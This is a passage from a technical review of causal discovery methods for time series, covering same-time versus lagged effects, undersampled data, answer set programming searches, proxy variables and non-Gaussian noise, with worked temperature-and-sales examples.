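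In the temperature example, previous sales are independent of the present temperature given the previous temperature, but become dependent once present sales are also known. The reversed model violates two of the conditions. It needs a lagged arrow from temperature to sales and a same-time arrow from sales to temperature, which form a cycle, and it reproduces the independence only because 0.3 cancels $-0.3$. The theorem excludes the reversed model by assumption, which is consistent with the two models being equivalent. That exclusion would be wrong for prices and sales if they affect each other.

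An alternative to these three conditions in the theorem allows lagged feedback and some violations of faithfulness but requires a restricted kind of equation. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) gives two suitable kinds: nonlinear effects with added Gaussian noise, and linear effects with added non-Gaussian noise.

Peters and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called TiMINo (time series models with independent noise), which fits a model of each series and checks whether the remaining noise is independent of the other series. If it finds no acceptable model, it returns "I do not know". They tested it on 100 simulated data sets of 2,000 time points from a linear Gaussian system of four variables with same-time and lagged effects. TiMINo returned the correct summary graph in 83% of the data sets, a wrong one in 7% and no graph in 10%. Linear Granger causality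 was correct in 13% and VAR-LiNGAM in 19%. The low score for VAR-LiNGAM is expected, because it needs non-Gaussian noise.

PCMCI+ uses the same information from the past but can leave a link without a direction. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) presents it as a method for strongly persistent series, which the PC algorithm, the standard search by conditional independence, handles poorly. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if it finds any set of neighbours that makes the pair independent. This set may include the cause's own previous value. If the cause changes slowly, conditioning on that value leaves little variation in the cause to detect, while the persistence of the effect remains as noise. The algorithm then drops a true link, and because it no longer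 conditions on that cause, it may keep false links elsewhere.

PCMCI+ has three phases. The first tests each variable's lagged candidates, each given only the strongest of the others. In the example, it keeps $x_{t-1}$ for temperature and both $x_{t-1}$ and $y_{t-1}$ for sales. The second phase links all same-time pairs and tests every remaining link, lagged or not, given sets of same-time neighbours and the lagged candidates of both variables. The link from $x_{t-1}$ to $y_t$ disappears given $x_t$, so this phase serves the same purpose as the correction in VAR-LiNGAM. The link between $x_t$ and $y_t$ remains. The last phase looks for colliders and applies the standard rules for directions. It finds $y_{t-1} \to y_t$ and no link between $y_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, so it directs the same-time link as $x_t \to y_t$.

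PCMCI+ leaves a same-time link unoriented when its rules don't determine a direction. This happens with an isolated pair of variables without memory, or when lagged effects run both ways between the two variables, because then no past value is linked to only one of them. PCMCI+ does not require a particular noise distribution and works with linear or nonlinear independence tests. It assumes faithfulness (or a somewhat weaker condition), unchanging causal relations, no latent common causes and no measurement error. In October 2026 Runge corrected the rule for ending the first phase, so that the phase now repeats its last round until it removes nothing more. The correction does not affect the numerical results or the proof that the method finds the right equivalence class with unlimited data.

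Runge compared PCMCI+ with the PC algorithm, VAR-LiNGAM and a method, similar to Swanson and Granger's, that applies the PC algorithm to VAR residuals. The basic simulation had five variables, 500 time points, Gaussian noise and persistence of up to 0.95. About 30% of the links between variables were same-time, and Runge scored these separately from the lagged links, using 500 simulated data sets per setting. As persistence rose, PCMCI+ recovered the directions of more same-time links, while the PC algorithm and VAR-LiNGAM recovered fewer. In the tests that varied the number of variables, PCMCI+ recovered more than twice as many of these directions as any other method. The residual method found same-time links well but recovered few of their directions, because it does not use lagged links to orient them.

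Gaussian noise again put VAR-LiNGAM at a disadvantage. When Runge made half of the noise terms non-Gaussian, VAR-LiNGAM recovered the direction of more same-time effects than PCMCI+ at low persistence, but still far fewer at high persistence. The better method therefore depends on both the persistence of the series and the distribution of the noise.

### Newer methods and real data

*Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (Sanchez, Machlanski and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tries to find same-time and lagged effects together. It estimates many possible causal orders and keeps the arrows on which most of them agree. The method assumes that effects are nonlinear and that the noise meets a condition which in practice means it is Gaussian, so the direction comes from the nonlinearity. The paper's main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of reported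 arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are reported, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. In simulations with three to six variables, the method's average score was 0.81, against 0.63 for the best competitor. The scored graph includes the lag of each arrow, so a lagged effect reported as a same-time one counts as an error. But the average combines same-time and lagged arrows, so it could hide weak results for the same-time ones.

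In *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) choose the causal order and weights that minimize the total squared error of all the equations, plus a small penalty for large weights. They assume that the noise terms are either non-Gaussian or equal in variance. Non-Gaussian noise cannot help this method, because squared errors depend only on variances and covariances.

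Assuming equal noise variances can help choose a direction, but the choice depends on the units. In the temperature example, the noise variances add up to 1.75 for either direction. If the shop counts sales in pairs, the total is about 1.19 for the true direction and 1.00 for the reverse, so minimizing the total without the penalty selects the wrong direction, from sales to weather. If the shop counts half-portions, the totals are 4 and 4.75, so minimizing selects the true direction.

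Their tests on real data are still a reason for caution about all of these methods. On seven sets of computer-monitoring data, with a maximum lag of three steps, the new method scored between 0.18 and 0.40, VAR-LiNGAM between 0 and 0.38, PCMCI+ between 0 and 0.32, and TiMINo between 0 and 0.18. The scores are low even though they are for summary graphs, which do not require the right lag.

### When the noise terms share a source

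All of these methods assign one direction or the other to a same-time link. If the link comes from subsampling, neither direction is correct, because a shock at a skipped step has affected both recorded values.

In the original system, warmth affects sales only one step later. If sales also keep half of their previous value, keeping every second reading again makes the noise terms correlated. Previous recorded sales still affect present sales, but they are independent of the present temperature given the previous recorded temperature. PCMCI+ therefore finds the same collider as before and draws a same-time arrow from temperature to sales. A regression would again give this arrow a weight of 0.32 instead of zero, and more data at the same interval would only make the result look more certain. If sales kept none of their previous value, PCMCI+ would leave the link unoriented, which is more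 cautious but still implies a same-time effect in one direction or the other.

The error also biases the lagged weights. At the recorded interval, one unit of warmth raises the next recorded sales by 0.8, and the VAR estimates this correctly. Correcting for a same-time effect removes bias when the effect is real, but here the effect is imaginary, so the correction introduces bias by reducing the direct weight to $0.8 - 0.32 \times 0.25 = 0.72$.

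VAR-LiNGAM has a different problem, which is that the two residuals in this example combine three independent sources: the latest shock to temperature, the skipped shock to temperature, and the shocks to sales. Independent component analysis can return only two sources from two residuals, and when the noise is non-Gaussian, no two weighted sums of these residuals are independent. VAR-LiNGAM still produces a causal order. With enough data, testing the estimated noise terms for independence could reveal the mistake, but if the noise is Gaussian, both causal directions pass the test.

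Peters and colleagues found the same pattern when they hid a common cause that reached one variable a step before the other. In 100 simulated data sets with strongly non-Gaussian noise, VAR-LiNGAM and Granger causality wrongly inferred an effect between the two variables, whereas TiMINo gave no answer. They also analysed 16,382 indoor and outdoor temperatures, recorded every five minutes. VAR-LiNGAM inferred that the indoor temperature affects the outdoor temperature, while TiMINo again gave no answer. Peters and colleagues suggest that the time of day may influence both the outdoor temperature and the use of heating. Giving no answer avoids inferring a false effect, but it does not show whether the shared source is a missing variable or a skipped reading.

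## Recovering the causal graph from a series sampled too rarely

Skipped readings come from the same system as the recorded ones, and their effects follow the same arrows. The links they create therefore contain clues about the causal time scale, and several methods use these links to infer the causal graph at that scale. These methods assume nothing about the distribution of the noise or the form of the effects, but they do assume that every cause takes exactly one step at the causal time scale to act, that the arrows stay the same over time, and that no latent variable acts at that scale. Under these assumptions, a same-time link in the records can only come from a skipped reading, not from one variable affecting the other at that moment.

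Every arrow has a lag of one step, so a summary graph at the causal time scale, called the fine graph, can omit the lags without losing information. The coarse graph summarizes the records in the same way. In it, $x \to y$ means that the previous record of $x$ affects the present record of $y$, and $x \leftrightarrow y$ means that $x$ and $y$ share a hidden source within one record.

### How skipping readings changes the graph

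Danks and Plis (2013), in *Learning Causal Structure from Undersampled Time Series*, give the rule that turns a fine graph into a coarse one. For records $k$ steps apart (much of this literature writes $u$ for $k$):

- The coarse graph contains $x \to y$ if one can get from $x$ to $y$ in the fine graph by following exactly $k$ arrows.
- The coarse graph contains $x \leftrightarrow y$ if some variable reaches both $x$ and $y$ by the same number of arrows, and that number is smaller than $k$.

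A path may visit a variable more than once, and the variable that reaches both ends may be $x$ or $y$ itself.

In the original temperature and sales example, the fine graph is $x \to y$ with a loop on $x$. At $k = 2$, the path $x \to x \to x$ preserves the loop and $x \to x \to y$ preserves the arrow. Temperature at the skipped step also directly affects both temperature and sales at the next step, which adds $x \leftrightarrow y$. These edges agree with the subsampled VAR. Without the loop, the fine graph has only the arrow $x \to y$. A directed edge at $k = 2$ requires a path of two arrows, and no variable has arrows to both $x$ and $y$, so every edge disappears.

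Skipping readings can also reverse arrows. *A Constraint Optimization Approach to Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the fine graph is a ring, $x \to y \to z \to x$. With every second reading missing, the coarse graph is $x \to z \to y \to x$, so all three arrows point the wrong way. Someone who relied on this graph to control $y$ would intervene on $z$, although $z$ affects $y$ only through $x$. If only every third reading is kept ($k = 3$), the ring turns into three separate self-loops, and at $k = 4$ the original ring returns.

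Most graphs do not repeat in this way as $k$ grows. Danks and Plis prove that if the fine graph has no cycles or loops, the coarse graph eventually has no directed edges and at most some bidirected ones. Graphs with feedback tend to gain edges instead. Call a set of variables a feedback group if each can reach every other by following arrows. If at least one of them has a loop, then from some $k$ onwards every variable in the group has a loop in the coarse graph, and every pair is joined by arrows both ways and a bidirected edge. A group of $n$ variables reaches this state by $k = 2(n-1)$. Two variables that affect each other, such as prices and sales, reach it at $k = 2$ if either has a loop.

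### Several fine graphs for one coarse graph

Recovering the fine graph from the coarse one is harder, because different fine graphs can give the same coarse graph. Two variables allow 16 fine graphs. At $k = 2$, eight of these, including the temperature and sales example, each give a coarse graph that no other fine graph gives. The other eight give only three coarse graphs between them. For example, the coarse graph is empty if the fine graph has only the edge $x \to y$, only the edge $y \to x$, or no edges. The solution to the inverse problem is therefore the set of all fine graphs that give the observed coarse graph, and this set may contain only one.

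The sets of fine graphs that produce the same coarse graph grow quickly as readings become rarer. Hyttinen and colleagues went through all 65,536 fine graphs with four variables and found that they produce 24,265 different coarse graphs at $k = 2$, 7,544 at $k = 3$ and 3,964 at $k = 4$, or an average of 2.7, 8.7 and 16.5 fine graphs per coarse graph. A fine graph chosen at random will usually be in a larger set than average, since larger sets contain more of the graphs.

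Even a simple chain can be ambiguous. Suppose heat brings visitors to a park, visitors buy ice cream, and heat, visitor numbers and sales each depend on their own previous values. At $k = 2$, the coarse graph shows whether heat also affects sales directly, because only a direct arrow produces a bidirected edge between them. At $k = 3$, the chain produces that edge too, since heat can reach sales through visitors in two steps and can also persist for two steps. The fine graphs with and without the direct arrow then have identical coarse graphs.

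### Searching for every consistent graph

If a matrix of zeros and ones represents the fine graph, its $k$th power gives the directed edges of the coarse graph, with any sum above one counted as one. Finding a fine graph that fits the coarse one therefore means finding a $k$th root of the coarse graph's matrix. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, prove that even deciding whether a root exists is NP-complete for any fixed $k$ of 2 or more, so no known method is fast in every case. Trying every candidate is impractical, since ten variables allow $2^{100}$ fine graphs.

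Their solution is to state the problem as logical rules and give it to a general-purpose solver. The rules are short:

1. Any arrow may be present or absent in the fine graph, unless prior knowledge rules one of these out.
2. A path followed by an arrow is a path one step longer.
3. Paths of length $k$, and pairs of equal paths shorter than $k$, give the edges of the coarse graph.
4. A candidate fails if its coarse graph differs from the measured one in any edge.

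The language for such rules is called answer set programming. When the solver finds that a few choices together lead to a contradiction, it rules out every candidate that combines them, so it doesn't have to check most candidates individually.

In tests with $k$ known to be 2, a tenth of the possible arrows present, and a limit of 1,000 solutions, the solver handled 65-variable graphs within an hour. An earlier search designed specifically for this problem reached 35 variables, a size the solver handled in a few seconds. Denser graphs take longer, partly because they have more solutions.

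Abavisani, Calhoun and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning from Undersampled Graphs*, add rules about feedback groups. Arrows between different groups can never form a cycle, and skipping readings leaves a group's membership unchanged unless all its cycle lengths share a common divisor greater than 1, as in the ring. These rules help most when the groups are small. Their method, sRASL, solved a 98-variable graph with 14 groups of seven in about 20 minutes. But when 32 variables formed a single group and $k$ was 4, it solved none of the test graphs within 24 hours. The size of the largest group therefore matters more than the number of variables, although the solver seems to reach its limit at about 100 variables. They argue that this is enough for much brain imaging, where researchers usually divide the brain into 50 to 100 regions and the largest group in a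 widely used set of simulated networks has seven members.

These methods recover the arrows of the causal graph but not the strength of each effect. *Causal discovery and inference* (2016), a review of the field, lists this and heavy computation as limitations of Danks and Plis's approach.

### When the sampling interval is unknown

Researchers often do not know $k$, the number of time steps from one reading to the next. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, a typical scanner takes a reading about every two seconds. If brain activity has a time step of 100 milliseconds, $k$ is 20. But each reading covers a small volume with eight to ten layers of neurons, so Abavisani and colleagues also consider a time step of one second possible, which would make $k$ equal to 2.

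Danks and Plis rely on features that are the same at every $k$. If the cycle lengths in each feedback group have no common divisor greater than 1, the coarse graph correctly shows which variables belong to which group and which groups affect which others, directly or indirectly. If only one variable in a group has a loop in the coarse graph, that loop must also exist in the fine graph. The arrows within a group remain unknown.

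*Rate-Agnostic (Causal) Structure Learning* (Plis, Danks and colleagues, 2015) presents three algorithms that find every fine graph that could produce the coarse graph at any undersampling rate $k$. On one six-variable graph, the fastest took nearly 1,000 minutes, while sRASL, which solves the same problem, took six seconds. Hyttinen and colleagues let the solver choose $k$ from a range such as 1 to 5. A finite range is usually enough, because most graphs stop changing once $k$ is large.

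Not knowing $k$ matters little in some cases and a great deal in others. In the temperature and sales example, the coarse graph is the same for every $k$ from 2 upwards, so it can't narrow $k$ down further, but it still determines the fine graph completely. In the ring, knowing that $k$ is 2 is enough to recover the true arrows, but if $k$ might also be 4, each arrow could point either way.

### When the coarse graph contains errors

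The discussion so far has assumed an exact coarse graph, but researchers must estimate it from data, and Cook, Danks and Plis show in *Learning Dynamic Structure from Undersampled Data* that subsampling makes even this hard. Hyttinen and colleagues include $x \to y$ if $x$ in the previous record and $y$ in the present one are dependent given all the other variables in the previous record. They include $x \leftrightarrow y$ if the two present values are dependent given the whole previous record. These tests can give wrong results when samples are small or effects cancel. In the earlier system where two routes had weights of 0.4 and $-0.4$, the tests would find a loop on each variable and a bidirected edge, but no arrow from one variable to the other. No fine graph produces that combination at any $k$, so an exact search would return nothing.

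With four variables there are about 4.2 million possible coarse graphs, counting directed and bidirected edges, and fewer than 0.6% of them can arise at $k = 2$. A single wrong edge will therefore often produce a graph that has no solution. The researcher can then tell that something is wrong, but still needs to recover a causal graph.

Hyttinen and colleagues estimate the fine graph by weighting each edge, and each missing edge, in the estimated coarse graph by how strongly the data support it. A solver then looks for the fine graph whose coarse graph has the lowest total weight of disagreements with the estimate. In simulations with six variables, 250 records and a known $k$ of 2, this recovered the fine graph much better than treating the coarse arrows as the fine ones. These weights also gave better results than equal weights, and the solver ran faster.

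When the true $k$ was either 2 or 3 and the solver had to choose, its accuracy was close to what it achieved when given the correct value. Fixing $k$ at 2 or at 3 for all the data sets gave mediocre results. The method still did quite well when one record in ten came a step too early or too late.

Resolving errors takes far more computation than solving an error-free graph. With 1,000 records, the search for the best solution was feasible only up to about 12 variables, compared with 65 for error-free graphs. Smaller samples took longer, probably because they contain more contradictions.

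Hyttinen and colleagues also applied the method to 7,265 hourly readings of temperature and humidity from six sensors in and around a house. The results for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ differed substantially. For $k$ between 10 and 12, which corresponds to time steps of five to six minutes, the temperature graph was more plausible. Outdoor temperature affected the shed, and no room affected the outdoor temperature. The data were not enough to determine how the outdoor temperature affects the rooms or how the rooms affect one another. This is expected from Danks and Plis's bound, since by $k = 10$ any feedback group among six variables that includes a self-loop has an edge from every variable to every other. Because $k$ was chosen for physical plausibility, the plausible result is weak evidence that the method can find the right interval by itself.

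Gaps at random times do less damage than regular ones. *ITSY* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear model with same-time and one-step effects while filling in missing values. If each time step is missing with probability one half, about a quarter of all pairs of neighbouring steps are still complete and show the one-step effects directly, whereas regular subsampling leaves no such pairs. In a small example from the paper, a standard method still estimates the graph correctly with one step missing, but its estimates of both kinds of effect get worse when every second step is missing.

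### Solution sets for brain imaging

Slow sampling is a serious problem in fMRI. In *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (2019), Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues applied a form of Granger causality to noise-free simulated neural activity recorded every 5 milliseconds. The method found every connection and its direction without error. Real scans are hundreds of times slower, and they measure blood oxygen rather than neural activity.

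sRASL can handle an imperfect coarse graph, and it often recovered the true fine graph after Abavisani and colleagues deleted one edge, except at high $k$. But its gains in simulations did not fully carry over to noisy data. Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*, adapted it for such data under the name RnR. Instead of one best graph, RnR returns all the graphs whose cost is close to the minimum. On 300 random graphs with $k$ between 2 and 4, this gave sets of about 50. Graphs with a lower cost tended to have fewer false arrows, but some of the most accurate ones had a higher cost and would have been lost if RnR had kept only the minimum. RnR also requires the number of arrows to be realistic for a brain network, and it gives bidirected edges priority over directed ones, partly because they help to determine $k$.

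RnR can start from the output of another method, even one that never produces bidirected edges. If that output has arrows both ways between two regions, RnR adds a bidirected edge and gives the two arrows low weights, since one of them may be false. On simulated fMRI data from Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, this correction raised the F1 score of existing methods by 12% on average. In another simulation, lengthening the interval between scans from one second to two or three made the other methods less accurate, but not RnR.

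These scores call for caution because the researchers assume that someone can pick the best graph from the set RnR produces. That is easy in a simulation, where the true graph is known, but a neuroscientist with 50 candidates would need other evidence to choose. The introduction mentions recordings from macaque brains, but the results it reports are for simulated signals. The researchers also warn that errors in the coarse graph may grow when the fine graph is recovered from it, and that some errors do more harm than others. The method they chose, which makes the fewest errors at the coarse scale, may therefore not give the best fine graph.

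### Using later values as proxies

In *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) try to narrow the set of possible graphs to one. If a variable has memory, its next recorded value contains information about its values at the skipped steps, so it can serve as a proxy, or observed stand-in, for those unobserved values.

In the example of heat, visitors and sales at $k = 3$, heat at time $t$ has a direct effect on sales only if it affects sales at $t+1$, which then carry over to $t+3$. Every indirect route passes through heat or visitors at $t+1$. If those two values had been recorded, one could hold them fixed, along with other relevant values from time $t$, and test whether heat at $t$ and sales at $t+3$ were still dependent. Because they were not recorded, Liu and colleagues use heat and visitors at $t+3$ as proxies.

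Liu and colleagues compare how the probabilities of the proxy and of the outcome change with the cause. Holding the proxies fixed would not work, because they are imperfect copies. Suppose, for simplicity, that visitors are the only unobserved link between heat and sales, and that their number is either high or low. At three temperatures, the probability of high visitor numbers is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Later visitor numbers, the proxy, are high with probability 0.8 if earlier numbers were high and 0.2 if they were low. Sales are high with probability 0.7 if earlier visitor numbers were high and 0.3 if they were low. The probabilities of high later visitor numbers at the three temperatures are then 0.26, 0.38 and 0.74, and those of high sales are 0.34, 0.42 and 0.66. Plotted against each other, the three pairs lie on a straight line, because heat affects both only through earlier visitors. A direct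 effect of heat on sales would usually move them off the line.

Liu and colleagues state that the recorded data determine the whole summary graph under these conditions:

- Each variable depends only on values one step earlier and on its own independent noise, in a way that does not change over time.
- The conditional independencies in the data are exactly those that the graph over time implies (the Markov and faithfulness conditions).
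- Every variable affects its own next value.
- A small change in a cause changes the distribution of its effect by at most a proportionally small amount (Lipschitz continuity).
- No function of an effect, apart from zero itself, has an expected value of zero at every value of the cause (completeness).

The method also works only if the summary graph has no cycles between different variables, which the appendix takes for granted. If sales also affected visitor numbers, the procedure would not hold visitor numbers fixed and could mistake the indirect effect of heat for a direct one.

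Even then, the test can miss a direct effect. Let heat be $a$, visitors $m = a + e_1$, later visitors $m' = m + e_2$, and sales $b = m - 0.5a + e_3$, with independent Gaussian noise terms of variance 1. The direct effect of $-0.5$ might arise because people prefer cold drinks in great heat. For a given $a$, sales are Gaussian with mean $0.5a$ and variance 2, which is also the distribution of $0.5m'$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1.5. The probabilities for sales are therefore a linear function of those for later visitors, and the test would find no direct effect. This example satisfies the continuity and completeness conditions, so even under those conditions a linear relation does not prove that there is no direct effect, though the absence of a linear relation is good evidence that there is one. To guarantee identification, the test would need a further condition that excludes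 such cases.

Much of the gain over the solution sets comes from assuming that every variable has memory. With two variables, that assumption leaves four possible fine graphs. Each produces a different coarse graph at every $k \ge 2$, so no proxy is needed. With three or more variables, proxies can supply information that the coarse graph lacks, as in the park example. The constraint-solving methods cannot distinguish the two fine graphs in that example, but they allow feedback and variables without memory.

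If $k$ is unknown, Liu and colleagues skip the step that uses $k$ to confirm some arrows without a proxy test, and test all the candidates. Errors in the coarse graph are a greater difficulty, because an arrow becomes a candidate only if that graph contains both the directed and the bidirected edge for the pair. If either edge is missed, the procedure cannot recover the arrow. Unlike the weighted search of Hyttinen and colleagues, it does not look for a fine graph that best fits conflicting evidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss many arrows when dependence in the data is weak.

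The proxy method was tested on simulated systems of five variables with both linear and nonlinear effects, $k$ from 2 to 5, and 600 to 1,200 records. It had a higher F1 score than four other methods in every setting. Surprisingly, the two of those four that ignore subsampling did slightly better than the two that allow for it. The comparison did not include the constraint-solving methods, so it does not show how much proxies improve on them.

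Liu and colleagues also analysed two brain scans, taken six months apart, from each of 558 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Among 90 brain regions, the method traced the shrinkage of brain tissue back to the hippocampus, the amygdala and the temporal lobe, which are known to degenerate early. Its ordering of the larger areas also matched earlier clinical findings. A method that ignores subsampling put the source in the frontal lobe and found mostly two-way effects. The match with clinical findings supports the overall direction of spread, but the order in which areas shrink cannot confirm the individual arrows, because one area can shrink before another without affecting it.

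## Using the shape of the noise or a second sampling rate

Even when the causal graph is known, slow sampling can hide the sign of an effect. For example, a single variable's new value might be $a$ times its previous value plus noise of variance 1. If every second reading is missing, each recorded value is $a^2$ times the previous recorded value plus noise of variance $1 + a^2$. Both $a = 0.5$ and $a = -0.5$ give a weight of 0.25 and a noise variance of 1.25. If the noise is Gaussian, the two recorded series have exactly the same distribution, even though the first variable drifts and the second tends to swing back and forth.

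With two variables, slow sampling can hide whether they affect each other at all. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data*, give this example:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each variable has a strong effect on the other, but at $k = 2$ the effects cancel. The noise terms in the records are also uncorrelated, with variances of 1.72. Two variables that never affect each other, with weights of about 0.85 and $-0.85$ on their own previous values, give the same weights and variances at $k = 2$, as do infinitely many other systems. The search methods in the previous section would return two fine graphs, one with only self-loops and one with only the arrows between the variables. Both are wrong, because the true graph has all four edges.

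### Splitting the noise into its sources

Non-Gaussian noise contains information that variances and covariances leave out. In the example, the noise in each record combines four shocks. The latest shock to each variable moves only that variable. The skipped shock to the first variable moves both by 0.6 times its size, and the skipped shock to the second moves them by the same proportion in opposite directions. If most shocks are tiny and a few are large, a plot of one variable's residuals against the other's has four lines of outlying points, two along the axes from the latest shocks and two along the diagonals from the skipped ones. The diagonal lines would be missing if the variables did not affect each other. With Gaussian noise, the plot is a round cloud whether or not they do.

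VAR-LiNGAM also relies on non-Gaussian noise, but it assumes that there are only as many sources as variables. Gong and colleagues allow $k$ sources per variable. Fitting a VAR to the records gives $A^k$ and the residuals, whose sources enter with the weights

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} I & A & A^2 & \cdots & A^{k-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of $L$ shows how one shock affects all the variables by the time of the next record. If the shocks are independent and non-Gaussian, the distribution of the residuals determines the columns, though not their order or scale. Shocks to the same variable at different steps have the same distribution, so we can group the columns by variable. Older shocks have smaller remaining effects, so we can then order the columns by the age of the shock. The columns for shocks one step old make up $A$.

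The theorem requires a known $k$, a stable system, no latent common causes, and noise that has a differently shaped distribution for each variable. (It also sets some technical conditions on these distributions.) Even then, symmetric noise can leave the signs open, because a shock and its negative are equally likely. In the temperature and sales example at $k = 2$, reversing the signs of both 0.5 and 0.8 changes nothing in the records. But in the reversed system, warmth makes the next step cooler and lowers sales. There are three ways to settle the signs:

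- The analyst may know that every variable has a positive effect on its own next value.
- The noise may be skewed. If hot spells are more extreme than cold ones, the largest skipped shocks raise both temperature and sales in the true system and lower both in the reversed one.
- If $k$ is odd, $A^k$ itself settles the signs, provided that $A$ is invertible, every variable has some memory, and the graph does not fall into separate parts.

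Skewed noise does not help with a single series, where the latest and skipped shocks all move the same variable. Let $h_1, h_2, \dots$ be independent variables with the same skewed distribution. If $a = 0.5$ and each shock has the form $h_1 - h_2/2$, the noise in a record is $h_1 - h_2/2 + h_3/2 - h_4/4$. If $a = -0.5$ and each shock has the form $h_1 + h_2/2$, the noise is $h_1 + h_2/2 - h_3/2 - h_4/4$, which has the same distribution. So the sign of $a$ in the one-variable example can remain undetermined even when the noise is not Gaussian.

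The published theorem fails to exclude this case and a more serious one. In the earlier example where temperature has no memory, the unrecorded heat looks like extra noise in recorded sales, so no analysis of the two series can distinguish that system from one where temperature has no effect on sales. Requiring that no two shocks enter the residuals in the same proportions would exclude both cases.

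### How well the method works

To estimate $A$, Gong and colleagues model each noise distribution as a mixture of Gaussians and look for the parameters that make the records most probable. An exact calculation has to include every combination of mixture components, which means more than a billion combinations per record with two components per shock, ten variables and $k = 3$. A faster approximation treats the shocks and their components as independent.

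They tested both versions on simulated pairs of series with $k$ of 2 or 3 and 100 or 300 records, using 20 data sets for each setting. With 100 records, $k = 2$ and noise consisting mostly of tiny shocks, the mean squared error in $A$ was 0.0007 for the exact version, 0.005 for the approximation and 0.013 for a version that assumed Gaussian noise. Two standard methods that first fill in the missing readings by interpolation had errors of 0.09 and 0.39. Neither did better than guessing zero for every weight, which would give an error of about 0.08 because the true weights were spread evenly between $-0.5$ and 0.5.

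The simulated noise was far from Gaussian, which favours the method. It was also symmetric, so at $k = 2$ no method can distinguish $A$ from $-A$. Errors as small as 0.0007 are possible only if something other than the records determined the sign.

When $k$ is unknown, Gong and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and measures how well it predicts the rest. This found the right value in all 50 of their simulated data sets. The results on real data were less clear. For daily temperature and ozone levels, $k = 2$ fitted best, but only slightly better than $k = 1$. At $k = 2$, the estimated effect in the direction known to be wrong was also closest to zero, at 0.009. (They name ozone as the cause. The labels are probably the wrong way round, since warm, sunny weather promotes the formation of ozone.)

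They also analysed hourly temperatures in and around a house. For the effect of outdoor temperature on the living room, $k = 4$ (15-minute steps) fitted best, but $k = 5$ fitted almost equally well. For the effect on the kitchen boiler, the fit kept improving up to $k = 5$, the highest value they tried. Cross-validation seems to work when the process has discrete steps and to give no definite answer when it may not have them.

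### Separating real same-time effects from skipped readings

Gong and colleagues assume that no same-time effects exist at the causal time scale. In *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models*, Tank, Fox and Shojaie drop this assumption. Their model is

$$\mathbf{x}_t = A\,\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + C\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

where $C$ gives the effect of each shock on all the variables within the same fine step. The weights of the sources in the residuals are now $C, AC, \dots, A^{k-1}C$. Non-Gaussian noise determines $C$ apart from the order and signs of its columns. If the noise is also skewed and $C$ is invertible, it determines $A$ as well. If the same-time arrows do not form a cycle, the data also give their directions, with no need to know the causal order beforehand.

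In principle, this can distinguish two explanations of a same-time correlation that covariances cannot. If heat affects sales within the fine step, the latest shock to temperature moves both variables. If the correlation comes only from skipped readings, the latest shock moves temperature alone, and only older shocks move both. However, the answer depends on $k$. An effect that takes ten minutes is a same-time effect in a model with hourly steps but a lagged one in a model with ten-minute steps. The exception for shocks that enter in the same proportions still applies.

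Estimation is difficult even with two series, because many different pairs of $A$ and $C$ fit the records almost equally well. Tank and colleagues started their search from 1,000 random points for each simulated data set. The estimates were reliable when the largest eigenvalue of $A$, which measures how slowly past effects fade, was above about 0.5 to 0.6, and much worse below that. With an eigenvalue of 0.5 and $k = 3$, only $0.5^3 \approx 0.13$ of an effect remains by the next record, so the records contain little information about what happened between them.

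For the temperature and ozone data, they used 30,000 starting points and compared models by a score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. The best model had $k = 2$ and same-time effects and scored 778, while the best model without same-time effects scored 791. Even with steps of half a day, much of the connection appeared within a single step. This is consistent with Granger's view that every cause takes time, since temperature could easily affect ozone within twelve hours. The estimated same-time effects ran in both directions, which may be because the model leaves out a common cause such as sunshine.

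### When one series has no gaps

Many data sets contain series recorded at different rates, such as monthly unemployment and quarterly output. Analysts often convert every series to the slowest rate, which discards information about the order of events.

Suppose sales are recorded at every step but temperature only at every second step. Half of the sales figures come one step after a recorded temperature, so regressing them on that temperature gives the true lagged weight of 0.8. The other half come two steps after a recorded temperature, and their weight on it is $0.8a$, where $a$ is the persistence of temperature. This weight is 0.4, so $a$ must be 0.5 and not $-0.5$, which resolves the ambiguity whatever the shape of the noise.

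In *Multivariate AR Systems and Mixed Frequency Data*, Anderson, Deistler and colleagues (2016) prove that this works for VARs with any number of series and lags. If at least one series has a reading at every step, the variances and covariances determine the model's parameters for almost all possible parameter values. These parameters include the covariance matrix of the noise at the causal time scale, so an analyst can see whether any same-time correlation remains at that scale. Covariances alone still do not show the direction of any causation behind that correlation.

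The proof uses covariances between each series and the past of the complete one. For example, the covariance between temperature and the previous step's sales is the same at every step, so one can estimate it from the steps that have a temperature reading. The only covariances missing from the data are those between slow series at certain gaps, and the proof does not use them.

"Almost all" means that the exceptions form a negligible part of the space of possible parameters. But a missing arrow is also an exception, since its weight is exactly zero, and causal graphs usually have many missing arrows. A result about almost all values therefore does not guarantee that a particular sparse graph is identifiable. Anderson and colleagues list the exceptions for two series with one lag, uncorrelated noise and every second reading of the slow series missing. Identification fails only if neither series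 affects the other and the slow one depends on its own past. The complete series then contains no information about the slow one, so the sign of that dependence is again ambiguous. They have no such list for longer lags.

Gersing, Sögner and Deistler (2025) extend the result to wandering series that share a stable long-run relation.

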